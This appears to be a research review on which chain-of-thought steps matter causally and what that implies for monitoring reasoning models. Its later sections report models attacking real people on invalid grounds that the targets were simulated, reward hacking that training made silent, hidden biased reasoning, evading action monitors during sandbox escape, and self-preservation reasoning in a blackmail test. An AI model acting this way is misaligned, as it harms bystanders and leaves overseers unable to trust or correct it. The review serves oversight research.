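Every trace has a sentence with the largest rise, so finding a boundary proves nothing by itself. The rise also tends to be sudden, which is better evidence. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. It often came 13% to 23% of the way through the trace in Gemma 4 26B, and 43% to 68% of the way through in GPT-OSS-20B.

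Scalena and colleagues call the steps after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning they accompany the answer without affecting it. To test this, they altered numbers in AIME traces from GPT-OSS-20B. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, but in only 61% when they cut the trace at the boundary and changed 20% of the numbers before it.

This comparison favours their conclusion, because the first condition keeps all the text up to the boundary, which is already enough to produce the answer. When they changed half of the numbers after the boundary, the answer changed in 28% of runs, so the model was evidently still using those later steps. Errors in these steps can do harm even if the correct versions add nothing.

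Like other forced-answer tests, this one would miss step 4 of the pens trace. Scalena and colleagues warn against treating the later steps as useless, since those steps might help the model estimate its own confidence or answer follow-up questions.

Finding the boundary by truncation takes a separate run for every sentence. The researchers therefore trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to recognise final guesses as the model writes. Stopping GPT-OSS-20B at the first guess the probe recognised saved 39% of the tokens on MATH-500 and kept 89% of the full accuracy. Waiting for five in a row saved 26% and kept 98%.

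### Signs of importance in the activations

Probes can also predict which steps matter before the boundary. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* defines important steps as a group, a small core that still leads the model to the right answer in at least four out of five attempts and that is reasonably probable text under the model.

The researchers first removed every step that stated the answer or was enough to produce it alone. They then kept only an opening part of each trace long enough to produce the answer, on average between a third and two thirds of the trace. They deleted steps from this part one at a time, restoring a step if the remaining text no longer passed both tests. They compared three ways of choosing which steps to delete first, using five reasoning models and two sets of mathematics problems. A smaller core of remaining steps means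 the method was better at finding unnecessary ones.

| Order of deletion based on | Core, HARP problems | Core, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients inside the model | 23% to 28% | 18% to 31% |
| Chance | 24% to 32% | 22% to 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's reading of the text | 32% to 41% | 31% to 43% |

The gradients measure how sensitive the probability of a later step is to small changes in the model's input at an earlier one. Ranking steps by gradient beat random order in nine of the ten comparisons, but usually by only a few points. A strong language model prompted to read the trace and rank its steps did worse than chance in all ten.

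The researchers next trained probes to tell important steps from removable ones. The probes used activations from the step itself and had no access to anything written after it. They were right about 80% of the time or more, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was right at most 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

These figures overstate the advantage of activations. The probes learned from thousands of labelled examples, while Gemini had none. The researchers also asked Gemini whether later sentences would remain logically supported, which is not quite what the labels record. They split the labelled steps at random, apparently without keeping steps from the same trace together, so a probe may have trained on other steps from the traces it was tested on.

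Yet altering a single step rarely made any difference, whether the researchers deleted it, replaced it with filler, paraphrased it or replaced its activations with an average from other contexts. This is consistent with the probe results, because the model can do without a step in the core when the rest of the trace makes up for it.

The title's claim that models "know" what is important is harder to support. A probe shows that the activations contain information about importance, not that the model uses it. The information also isn't specific to the model that wrote the trace. When the researchers ran one model's traces through a different model and trained a probe on the second model's activations, the probe predicted the first model's important steps about equally well. The second model received only the text, so the text must contain much of the information, even though Gemini couldn't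 extract it when asked directly.

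## Does discourse structure pick out the steps that matter?

Most of the evidence suggests that a discourse graph doesn't pick out the same steps as resampling, but some of that evidence is weaker than it first appears. If the graph did pick out the same steps, researchers could usually skip the rollouts. Annotating a trace with a discourse graph costs about $2, while resampling every sentence of an average trace takes about 30 million tokens.

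### Suppression scores against discourse links

*ReasoningFlow* contains the most direct comparison. The researchers took traces from QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B and scored pairs of steps by attention suppression, as Bogdan and colleagues had done. Then they checked whether the high-scoring pairs were the ones linked in the discourse graph.

The check ranks the pairs by score and computes precision and recall at each point in the ranking. Precision is the share of pairs up to that point that are discourse links, and recall is the share of all discourse links found by that point. Suppression scores beat a random ranking, but a random ranking is easy to beat because less than 1% of pairs are links. A QwQ-32B trace on AIME has about 456 steps on average, which makes over 100,000 possible pairs, and a typical step has only one or two incoming links.

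A harder baseline ignores the model and links each step to the nearest one before it, then the nearest two, and so on. The suppression scores did not significantly outperform it for either model, on AIME or on GPQA. Neighbouring steps tend to have discourse links, and blocking a step tends to affect the sentences just after it, so distance alone could produce most of the agreement.

The researchers also examined 30 pairs whose suppression scores were among the highest but that had no direct link in the graph. For 7 of them, the annotation lacked a link it should have had. The other 23 were connected only indirectly, through other steps, or not at all.

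*ReasoningFlow* treats all 23 as evidence that influence inside the model differs from the structure of the text, but the indirect connections are weak evidence for that. In the pens trace, step 3 (£8) feeds step 6 (£7.20), which feeds step 7. If blocking step 3 had a strong effect on step 7, the pair would count as a mismatch, even though the graph connects them through step 6. The paper gives a single figure for indirectly connected and unconnected pairs, so the number of real contradictions could be much smaller than 23.

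### What the comparison leaves open

The annotation instructions probably helped the nearest-steps baseline. According to the prompt for labelling links, a step's sources are usually close to it, with a few exceptions such as restatements. A model annotating under that prompt will tend to choose nearby steps, as will a baseline that uses only distance. A fairer test would compare pairs the same number of steps apart and check whether those with a discourse link have higher suppression scores than those without.

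Both measures are also noisy. The annotating model's links agreed only moderately with human annotations, and suppression scores agreed only weakly with resampling. If suppression is a poor measure of influence, its failure to match the discourse links is weak evidence that those links don't match influence.

The comparison also covers only two models of the same size, because larger ones wouldn't fit on the researchers' hardware, and only one of the two is a reasoning model. It concerns the effect of one step on another, whereas a load-bearing step has to affect the answer. A graph could therefore have many wrong links and still lead to the right shortlist of steps, or have perfect links and lead to a shortlist full of steps like step 5 of the pens trace, which the model would have written on almost any run.

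The safest conclusion is that neither measure can replace the other. Supporting the paper's broader claim, that causal dependencies between steps don't reflect discourse structure, would require a better measure of causal dependence.

### Finding consequential steps by reading

Du and colleagues tested whether a language model could read a trace and find its consequential steps, defined as those that clearly shifted the probability of the final answer when measured with rollouts.

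One of their examples shows why this is hard. In a long trace on a geometry problem, the model writes that there may be "an error in the problem setup", and the probability of its eventual answer doesn't change. Later it writes that the error may be "in the coordinate assignment for point A". This sentence uncovers a wrong sign and raises the probability from about 52% to 94%. Both sentences begin with "Alternatively, maybe" and express doubt about earlier work, so a discourse scheme would give them the same label.

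The first group of readers consisted of four Qwen models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, that were not trained for the task. Each received the question, the correct answer, the whole trace and one step, and estimated how much that step had changed the probability of the final answer. The second group consisted of the same four models after training on rollout results from other traces.

Only about 2% of steps were consequential, so Du and colleagues scored each reader on how well it ranked those steps above the rest. A random ranking scores about 0.02. The best possible score is about 0.6 rather than 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts and are somewhat noisy. The best untrained reader scored 0.065 on question sets that the trained readers had practised on, and 0.080 on a set that the trained readers had not seen. When the researchers instead asked readers for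 the chance before and after the step and took the difference, readers of every size did no better than random.

Training helped a lot, but mainly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. The table shows the share of steps that were actually consequential among the 0.5% that the trained readers ranked highest.

| Traces | Familiar question sets | New question set | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
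| Wrong final answer | 55–60% | 55–72% | 61–62% |
| Right final answer | 8–16% | 18–29% | 72% (familiar), 56% (new) |

The top row is impressive, but its budget of 0.5% is less than one step of a 144-step trace. When the readers could pick 2% of the steps, about three per trace, their precision on wrong answers fell to roughly half of the best possible. Their precision on right answers was low at every budget.

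These traces came from a 1.7-billion-parameter model with its thinking mode off. Traces from an 8-billion-parameter model gave similar results. With thinking mode on, consequential steps were even rarer, at about 0.5%, and the trained readers were further below the best possible score.

### Why right answers are harder to read

Part of the explanation is that a step's advantage depends on how likely the model was to write it and on what happens when the model writes something else, and the trace doesn't show either. Someone reading the pens trace can see that step 4 leads to the discount, but not whether the model checks for discounts on 60% of runs, which would make the step consequential, or on 99%, which wouldn't.

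A mistake is easier to spot because it appears in the text. If a model writes that 12 times 60p is £7.40, a reader can check the sum and guess that the answer changed there. When a run reaches the right answer, nothing in its text marks the point where other runs went wrong.

Du and colleagues suggest that another reason is that wrong traces often have a consequential step at the very end, where the model states its answer, so a reader can score well by always flagging that sentence. A second experiment, which measured how far each step moved the chance of the *correct* answer, supports this explanation. The two measures differ only for wrong traces. On the second measure, the trained readers' advantage on wrong traces disappeared, and they did at least as well on right ones, relative to chance.

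These results suggest that the readers could find the sentence where a particular wrong answer appears, but had much more trouble finding where the model lost its chance of reaching the right one. Someone debugging a trace would usually care more about the second.

None of these readers used a discourse parse, so the experiment doesn't rule out that one would help. But a parse is made from the same text, and a 27-billion-parameter model should be able to learn most of what the parse labels record. The trained readers also hardly improved with size, which suggests that the text itself limited them. Explicit labels could still help if the readers had too few examples to learn from.

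Gemini 2.5 Pro's worse-than-chance ranking of steps in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* points the same way.

### What people think a step depends on

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested people on a related task in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They used 30 traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for 15 GSM8K problems. To find out whether a sentence depended on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept the others, and had the model write the later sentence again. The model always chose its most probable next token, so any difference came from the deletion. A language model judged whether the new sentence had a clearly different meaning.

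Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. For each question, they had to choose which of four marked sentences would change a later target sentence if removed. As a hint, they saw how the changed sentence would begin. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Participants with a scientific or technical background did no better than the others, and neither did those who spent longer on a question. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

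These are poor results, but one of the sample questions makes me doubt what they measure.

In the problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Most readers would probably choose another option, which restates the problem, including the 60 metres.

The restatement doesn't count as a cause because the model can still get the 60 metres from the question without it. This is the redundancy problem again. In an easy word problem, nearly everything in the early sentences also appears in the question, so the sentences that pass the test will often be ones that affect what the model writes next rather than ones that supply its figures. Always taking the most probable token makes this worse. If two continuations are almost equally likely, a trivial change can switch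 the model from one to the other, and the deleted sentence then counts as a cause.

Participants were also right more often on traces from DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than on those from Qwen3-32B (20.9%). A score below chance suggests that something drew people towards a wrong option, which would happen if they followed the content while the correct answer depended on something else.

The study by Levy and colleagues therefore shows that people can't predict what deleting a sentence will do. It is weaker evidence that they misunderstand where a figure came from. Discourse annotators also connect sentences by content, so they would probably have made similar choices, and their links would also be poor predictors of the effects of this kind of deletion.

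### Evidence that the text helps

The best evidence for discourse labels is that they predict importance on average. In the experiment by Bogdan and colleagues, plans and expressions of uncertainty had higher counterfactual importance than calculations. But those two categories made up 29.5% of the sentences, or about 43 in an average trace. A researcher who can test only 20 sentences would still have to choose among them, and the two doubts in the geometry trace show that the category helps little with that choice.

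In *KisMATH*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) built a different kind of graph, using only the mathematical expressions in the text. A program starts at the answer and looks back for expressions that are identical to it or share a part with it. It links those to the answer, then repeats the search from each of them until it reaches the question. In the pens trace, it would go from £7.20 to the £8 in step 6, and from there to the £8 in step 3.

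They built graphs for 1,671 problems and tested 15 open models by blocking attention to every expression in the reasoning that appeared in the graph. The models became much less certain of the answer. On GSM8K, this changed the first token of the answer in 70.9% of cases on average, while blocking all the other text in the reasoning changed it in 10.3%. So on easy problems like these, the expressions in the graph affect the answer far more than the words around them.

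On MATH-500 and AIME, however, the two usually did not differ significantly. Saha and colleagues suggest that harder reasoning depends more on connecting words such as "so" and "but", which show how the expressions relate. If they are right, discourse structure matters most in the traces where people most need help finding the important steps.

The experiment can't show which steps those are. Blocking every expression also blocks the last one, which usually states the answer. The graphs also link roughly 40% of all possible pairs, so they don't narrow the search much. Step 4 of the pens trace contains no expression, so it could never appear in a graph. OpenAI's o3 wrote all the traces, so the experiment measures how the 15 models read another model's reasoning.

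Saha and colleagues also found that the models gave higher probability to the expressions along a path from question to answer than to random tokens from elsewhere in the trace. They take this as a sign that models internally represent something like the graph. A simpler explanation is that the result of a calculation is easier to predict than an ordinary word, since 4 times £2 can only be £8, but a sentence can start in many ways. Comparing these expressions with expressions off the path would distinguish the two explanations.

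A third piece of evidence, described in *ReasoningFlow*, comes from Zhong and colleagues (2026), who trained probes on the difference between a model's activations at two steps. In artificial logic problems with known premises, the probes could identify which step followed from which. Activations can therefore contain information about inference links, and attention suppression may be too crude to reveal it. But the probes were trained on labelled examples of those links, and a probe can find information that the model never uses.

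### Rhetorical relations inside the model

Two studies looked for rhetorical relations themselves. In *Discursive Circuits*, Miao and Kan (2025) gave GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, the start of a sentence and two possible endings. For example, "Bob is hungry, so" should end with him going to the canteen, while "Bob is hungry, but" should end with the canteen being closed. Using a fast approximation to activation patching, they found that about 200 of the model's internal connections were enough to restore around 90% of its preference for the right ending. The connections identified using one annotation scheme, the Penn Discourse Treebank, also worked on examples from RST.

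Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) did something similar in *For What Reason?* with two larger models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The models filled in "able" or "unable" in sentences such as "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam", where changing "so" to "yet" reverses the answer. Swapping activations at "so" or "yet" could change the answer in the early to middle layers. Swapping them at the end of the sentence could change it in the middle layers, and the later layers mostly passed the decision on.

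So language models represent at least some rhetorical relations internally, and those representations affect which words come next.

That doesn't make the relations a guide to load-bearing steps. Both studies used short sentences designed so that the answer depends on the connecting word. In a trace, a model could correctly represent "12 is more than 10" as support for "so it does" and still get £7.20 some other way. A step's importance also depends on what would have happened without it, and a representation of the relation needn't contain that information. The model could represent step 4 as a challenge to step 3 in the same way whether it makes that check on most runs or hardly ever.

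A useful next experiment would be to disable these connections at a single step of a real trace and see whether the final answer changes.

### The hexadecimal trace by its labels

In the hexadecimal trace, resampling clearly showed that sentence 13, which proposes converting the number to decimal, caused the sharp rise towards the correct answer of 19 bits. Here is one way to label the sentences around it using the scheme from *ReasoningFlow*, as an illustration rather than a published annotation.

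| Sentence | What it does | Label | Incoming link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Multiplies 5 by 4 to get 20 bits | Conclusion | infer from the question |
| 9 | Questions whether that is always right | Reflection | uncertain from 8 |
| 10 | Decides that it is | Reflection | positive from 8 |
| 11 | Repeats the 20 | Restatement | restate from 8 |
| 12 | Proposes a check, by conversion or by looking for a leading zero | Planning | verify from 8 |
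| 13 | Proposes converting to decimal | Planning | backtrack or decompose from 12 |

The figure of 19 bits first appears in sentence 41. Following the infer and execute links back from there, we reach sentence 13, because the formula in sentences 14 to 19 carries out the plan in sentence 13. We don't reach sentences 8 to 12, which is good because a reader might easily have chosen sentence 12 for its mention of the leading zero. But we also reach most of the sentences from 14 to 41, so sentence 13 is only one of perhaps two dozen sentences that this method picks out.

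The sentence would stand out more if it were also on the list of turning points, which includes verify and backtrack links, but that depends on a debatable label. It opens with "Alternatively", which suggests backtrack, but sentence 12 had already mentioned conversion, which suggests decompose, a link from a broad plan to one of its parts. Choosing backtrack because we know the sentence was important would be circular.

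An RST tree would probably rank sentence 13 low because, like step 4 of the pens trace, it would be the satellite in a Solutionhood relation. The results of the conversion would be nuclei. Attention suppression doesn't single out sentence 13 either. The long-range links that Bogdan and colleagues highlight from this part of the trace start at sentence 12, when the chance of a correct answer was still falling.

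### An experiment on nuclei

The papers cited here don't test whether RST nuclei are the load-bearing steps, since none of them scores nuclei against resampling. Doing so would take fairly little new compute, because Du and colleagues have already published their rollouts and labeled over 7,500 steps as consequential.

The first task would be to parse those traces and score every unit with Marcu's importance measure and the later version that counts satellite links. The published rollouts start at blank lines, so a step may contain several units and could take the highest score among them. Trained analysts should also draw trees for a sample of the traces. Otherwise, a bad result could mean that nuclei are the wrong steps or that the parser failed to find them.

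The scores would then need to beat some simple baselines:

- The step's position in the trace, since statements of the question and the answer come at predictable places and score highly in a tree.
- Its length, since a longer step has more room to contain something important.
- Its category, such as plan or calculation.
- A trained reader of the kind that Du and colleagues tested.

Scoring should exclude sentences that only state the final answer, because they are easy to find and would inflate the scores of any method that favours conclusions. For the same reason, results should be reported separately for traces with right answers and traces with wrong ones.

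A practical measure of success is recall at a fixed budget. If a researcher can test 20 steps per trace, recall is the share of consequential steps that are among the 20 with the highest scores. Choosing 20 of 144 steps at random would find 14% of the consequential ones on average. If about 1.8% of steps are consequential, a trace of that length has two or three.

Distinguishing a method with 40% recall from a baseline with 30% would take about 360 consequential steps if the two were tested on separate samples. The published data contain many times that number. However, steps from the same question are not independent, so the analysis should treat the question as the unit when estimating the margin of error.

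The experiment should also use a second measure of importance. Advantage alone is not a fair test of a theory about content, because it misses predetermined steps. Counterfactual++ importance uses only rollouts where the idea never appears, so it would capture the importance of step 5 in the pens trace. This measure would need new rollouts, but a few dozen traces might be enough for a first result.

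Conclusions sit higher in an RST tree than plans do, so nuclei will probably do better on this second measure than on advantage. If they don't outperform position and length on either measure, there would be little reason to use RST for this purpose.

### Testing a shortlist

Even an imperfect parse could reduce the cost of resampling by choosing which steps to test. The saving is smaller than it first seems. Cutting 144 sentences to 20 looks like a saving of 86%. But in a full test, the rollouts from just after one sentence also serve as the rollouts from just before the next, and that no longer works if the chosen sentences are scattered through the trace. Each one then needs its own set before and after:

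$$20 \times 2 \times 100 \times 2{,}100 \approx 8.4 \text{ million tokens.}$$

The full test takes about 30 million, so the saving is about 72%. It would be larger if some of the chosen sentences were next to each other.

A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Annotate the trace and walk back from the answer along infer and execute links.
2. Add any plan with an incoming verify or backtrack link.
3. Remove restatements and sentences that only state the answer.
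4. Keep up to 15 of the remaining sentences, giving preference to plans and doubts.
5. Add five sentences at random from the rest of the trace.
6. Resample from just before and just after each of the 20.

The five random sentences from each trace measure what the shortlist misses. In one trace they will rarely include an important step, but 20 traces give 100 sentences, which is enough to notice if the discarded text contains many important steps.

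There is also an alternative to the shortlist that doesn't require reading the text. The chance of an answer often stays level and then jumps, so a researcher could run rollouts from 15 evenly spaced points, find the intervals where the chance changes, and keep halving each one until a single sentence is left. With about ten sentences per interval, each jump takes three or four more points. A trace with three jumps would need about 27 points, or 5.7 million tokens, which is less than the shortlist needs.

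Halving would miss a rise and a fall that cancel out within one interval, and the noise in 100 rollouts could hide a small jump. Halving also can't find a predetermined step such as step 5 of the pens trace, which walking back through the graph finds. Halving still looks like the better first choice for finding turning points, while the graph is more useful for choosing which predetermined steps to test by counterfactual++ importance or by editing.

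## What this means for faithfulness and for monitoring

Someone supervising a model usually cares less about which sentence shifted the answer than about whether something has gone wrong, such as the model making a mistake, exceeding its permissions or following a plan nobody asked for. A monitor is a program that looks for these problems. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the typical arrangement, in which one language model reviews another's actions and the reasoning text it used to plan them. The monitor can then block an action or send it to a person.

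AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. Suppose a shop uses a model to quote prices, and the model writes, "The customer won't notice if I leave out the discount." A monitor can flag that sentence without knowing whether it caused the wrong quote.

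A monitor can also be useful even if most of its flags are wrong. If one quote in 1,000 is dishonest, a monitor that flags 80% of dishonest quotes and 1% of honest ones would flag 80 dishonest quotes and 999 honest ones out of 100,000. Only about 7% of the flags would be right, but a reviewer would have about 1,100 quotes to check instead of 100,000, and those would include most of the dishonest ones.

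### The case for reading traces

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons to expect useful evidence in a trace. Some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing down intermediate results, and models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't have to.

The first reason is stronger because it doesn't depend on how the model tends to behave. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, so a long enough series of dependent calculations has to go through the text. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) tested this and stated their result in the title, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*.

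*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, found that longer traces are generally easier to monitor, and that a weak monitor does better when it can read the trace. It also found that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger model that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, although this takes more compute overall.

Finding the load-bearing steps in a trace doesn't make the trace an accurate explanation of how the model reached its answer. In the triangle example from Barez and colleagues, the model stated one hypotenuse but used another. Tests that edit the text can't establish whether a trace is accurate either, because they can overstate or understate how much a model relies on its stated steps.

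The two positions are compatible, but the argument from necessity covers only decisions that need written reasoning. A model that has to plan twenty dependent actions will probably leave evidence of the plan in its chain of thought, but it can omit a discount or prefer one job applicant to another without writing out any reasoning.

### Hints that spread through the reasoning

Macar and colleagues studied an influence of this second kind. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with and without a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They ran each version 100 times and kept 40 questions where the hint made the suggested answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they hand-picked one trace that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the hint.

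They then tested how much of the hint's influence the text carried:

1. Cut the trace off after its first sentence.
2. Put that sentence after the same question, with the hint removed.
3. Have the model continue from there 100 times, and count how often it gives the suggested answer.
4. Repeat with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end.

The model gave the suggested answer more often as more of the trace was present, even though it could no longer see the hint. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for it. The reasoning was plausible enough that the model didn't immediately reject it. Across all the traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

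Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". They think the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to go back over a step. They prefer this explanation to the view that the model settles on the hinted answer first and then invents an argument for it, partly because hints fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time.

Some of the rise would have occurred without any hint, because the researchers chose traces that ended at the suggested answer, and a growing argument for B tends to lead a model to B wherever the argument came from. Bachmann and colleagues proved something similar for traces that end correctly. A useful control would transplant traces from the unhinted prompt that reached the same wrong answer. If their curves looked the same, the gradual rise might be typical of these questions and have little to do with hints. The drop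 in "Wait" is better evidence of a nudge, because it comes from the full set of traces.

### Why a search for decisive steps can miss a bias

Suppose the share of rollouts reaching the hinted answer rises evenly from 20% to 80% over a 60-sentence trace, so each sentence adds one percentage point. Du and colleagues calculated that detecting a 10-point shift takes about 392 rollouts at each position. The number grows with the inverse square of the shift, so detecting a one-point shift would take about 39,000.

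KL divergence hides the bias even if the estimates are perfect. A single sentence that moved the share from 20% to 80% would score 0.83 nats. The 60 small shifts would score between 0.0002 and 0.0003 each, or about 0.014 in total, because the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the shift when the shift is small. A researcher who ranked the sentences by importance would conclude that little had happened in this trace. Signed differences in percentage points avoid the problem, since they add up to 60 in both cases.

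The halving search for turning points would also behave oddly here. It would find a change in every interval, and dividing an interval would only produce two smaller changes. That result is informative if the researcher reports it instead of just naming the sentence with the largest score.

### Names on a résumé

The same difficulty appears in a more consequential decision in the résumé study by Macar and colleagues, where Qwen3-8B chose whom to interview. The names on the résumés were stereotypically Black or White and female or male. Models' decisions can vary with such names, but their traces almost never mention ethnicity or gender as a reason.

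Kinds of sentence that were more common in traces for the Black woman's name than in traces for the White man's tended to raise the chance of an interview. The correlation was 0.25, which is unlikely to be chance but accounts for only about 6% of the variation. The name therefore seems to affect which ordinary remarks the model makes. One such remark, that the candidate is overqualified, pushes strongly towards rejection.

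They also ran a regression for each résumé to estimate how much of the name's effect passes through the sentences. On average, the presence or absence of 16 kinds of sentence accounted for 77.5% of that effect, and the result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

That percentage may be too high. The regression includes whether a sentence appeared, but doesn't test whether the sentence changed anything. A sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is no" would seem to transmit the name's effect even though it has almost no effect of its own. If any of the 16 kinds of sentence were like this, they would inflate the estimate.

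A monitor reading one of these rejections would find a sensible comment about seniority and have no reason to flag it. The bias shows only when someone compares many traces with different names.

### Four cases

Suppose the customer in the shop example wants 12 pens, and the prompt includes a note that staff earn a bonus on full-price sales. The correct quote is still £7.20. Below are four invented cases, with the result each method would give.

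| Case | Text in the trace | Parser | Resampler | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load-bearing and truthful | "Wait, I should check whether the discount applies." | A plan to verify the £8 | A large shift towards £7.20 | Nothing to flag |
| Load-bearing but misleading | "The discount is only for trade accounts." | A premise of the £8 quote, with no source in the prompt | A large shift towards £8 | Nothing, unless it checks the claim against the prompt |
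| Idle but revealing | "A full-price sale earns the bonus, too." | A comment that supports no conclusion | Almost no shift | A possible motive |
| Absent from the text | None. The trace goes straight from £8 to the answer. | A complete argument for £8 | No sentence that mentions the cause | Nothing in the reasoning, though the price is wrong |

In the first case, the methods complement each other. The parser shows what the check responds to, and the resampler shows that the check mattered. The monitor contributes the least, but it is correct not to flag anything.

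The second case is the most dangerous for anyone who treats causal importance as a sign of honesty. The sentence about trade accounts does lead to £8, so a resampler would give it a high score, even though the rule it states doesn't exist. A parser could help, because an annotator looking for the source of the claim would find none in the prompt. A monitor could do the same check if instructed to.

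Something like this happened during a cybersecurity test at AISI in July 2026. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. In simulated reruns, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

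The investigation doesn't establish whether those justifications were load-bearing, so removing them might have prevented some attacks or made no difference. In either case, a trace that describes the targets as simulated makes a harmful action look acceptable to a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model appears to believe it is in a simulation.

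The third case is a reason not to shorten a trace before monitoring it. The comment about the bonus comes after the model has settled on £8, so deleting it changes nothing. A method that keeps only the load-bearing steps would therefore remove it. The self-preservation sentences in the blackmail experiment also had almost no measured effect, but an overseer would want to see them. The monitor should report such a sentence as a reason to investigate, not as the motive, because the model might have quoted £8 without the note.

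In the fourth case, no method that uses only the text can find the cause. A resampler could find it by removing the note from the prompt and counting how often the quote changes. A monitor with access to the price list could still catch the wrong price without identifying the cause.

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of omission inside five small open models. They had each model answer questions both directly and after reasoning, then used a sparse autoencoder to separate its activations at the answer into many features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. Removing the features the two runs shared made the direct answer much less probable, while removing the same number of other features had little effect. Some of the important shared features had no counterpart in the words of the trace.

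That last finding comes from a case study, so it doesn't show how common such omissions are. The study also used only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, where the written reasoning is least necessary.

### What happens when training penalises the text

A developer who finds troubling sentences in a model's reasoning might be tempted to train them away. Google did something close to this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) also applied to the model's written reasoning.

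According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% fall makes the change look better than it was, and a monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement. At the start, 89 of every 100 shortcuts were open and 11 were silent. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the features that accompany them, those 100 would have become 126 by the end, with 80 open and 46 silent. Open shortcuts would have fallen by only about 10%, while silent ones would have roughly quadrupled.

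*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from the report that also describes a comparison run in which the reasoning was no longer visible and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty itself changed the text. Google analysed only a small run that was not part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

The penalty moved shortcuts from the text into the fourth case. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A blanket rule against training on reasoning could have drawbacks too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that supervising a model's individual reasoning steps could improve safety, and that this might be the right choice even if it makes traces harder to monitor.

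### Monitoring at the end of 2026

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) describes how overseers might gradually lose the ability to monitor models. AISI has since tested new models for this before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports the results and finds that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

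One of those properties is a model's need to write things down. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested earlier reached only about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and skill at mathematics doesn't show that a model could plan a long series of harmful actions without writing. But the argument from necessity applies only to tasks too hard for a model to do without writing, and that limit is rising quickly.

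If a model can do more without writing out its reasoning, more of the steps it does write will be dispensable, and interventions on the text will reveal less. When no step in a trace seems to matter, the text may therefore be a poor place to look for the cause of the model's answer.

Monitoring also depends on how much control a model has over what it writes. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, even when told that someone was monitoring them. In newer tests, AISI found that recent models are better than older ones at leaving out content when explicitly instructed to, although they still have trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

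Developers may not notice the change when it happens. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on this kind of control than any current model, but nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links ordinary progress in AI to how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. Models that predict text better before reasoning training can do more without writing, and some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase control over the reasoning. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, which is fair, since a model that could hide something won't necessarily do so. It still concludes that models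 will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

If the chain of thought stops being informative, overseers will have to rely more on actions. AISI tested a monitor that could see only actions while models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI excluded the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so the successes were about 16% of all its runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

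The monitor caught nearly all the cases that needed the most complicated actions. This fits the reasoning of Korbak and colleagues, because a more elaborate plan gives an overseer more to notice. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful.

### Auditing one decision

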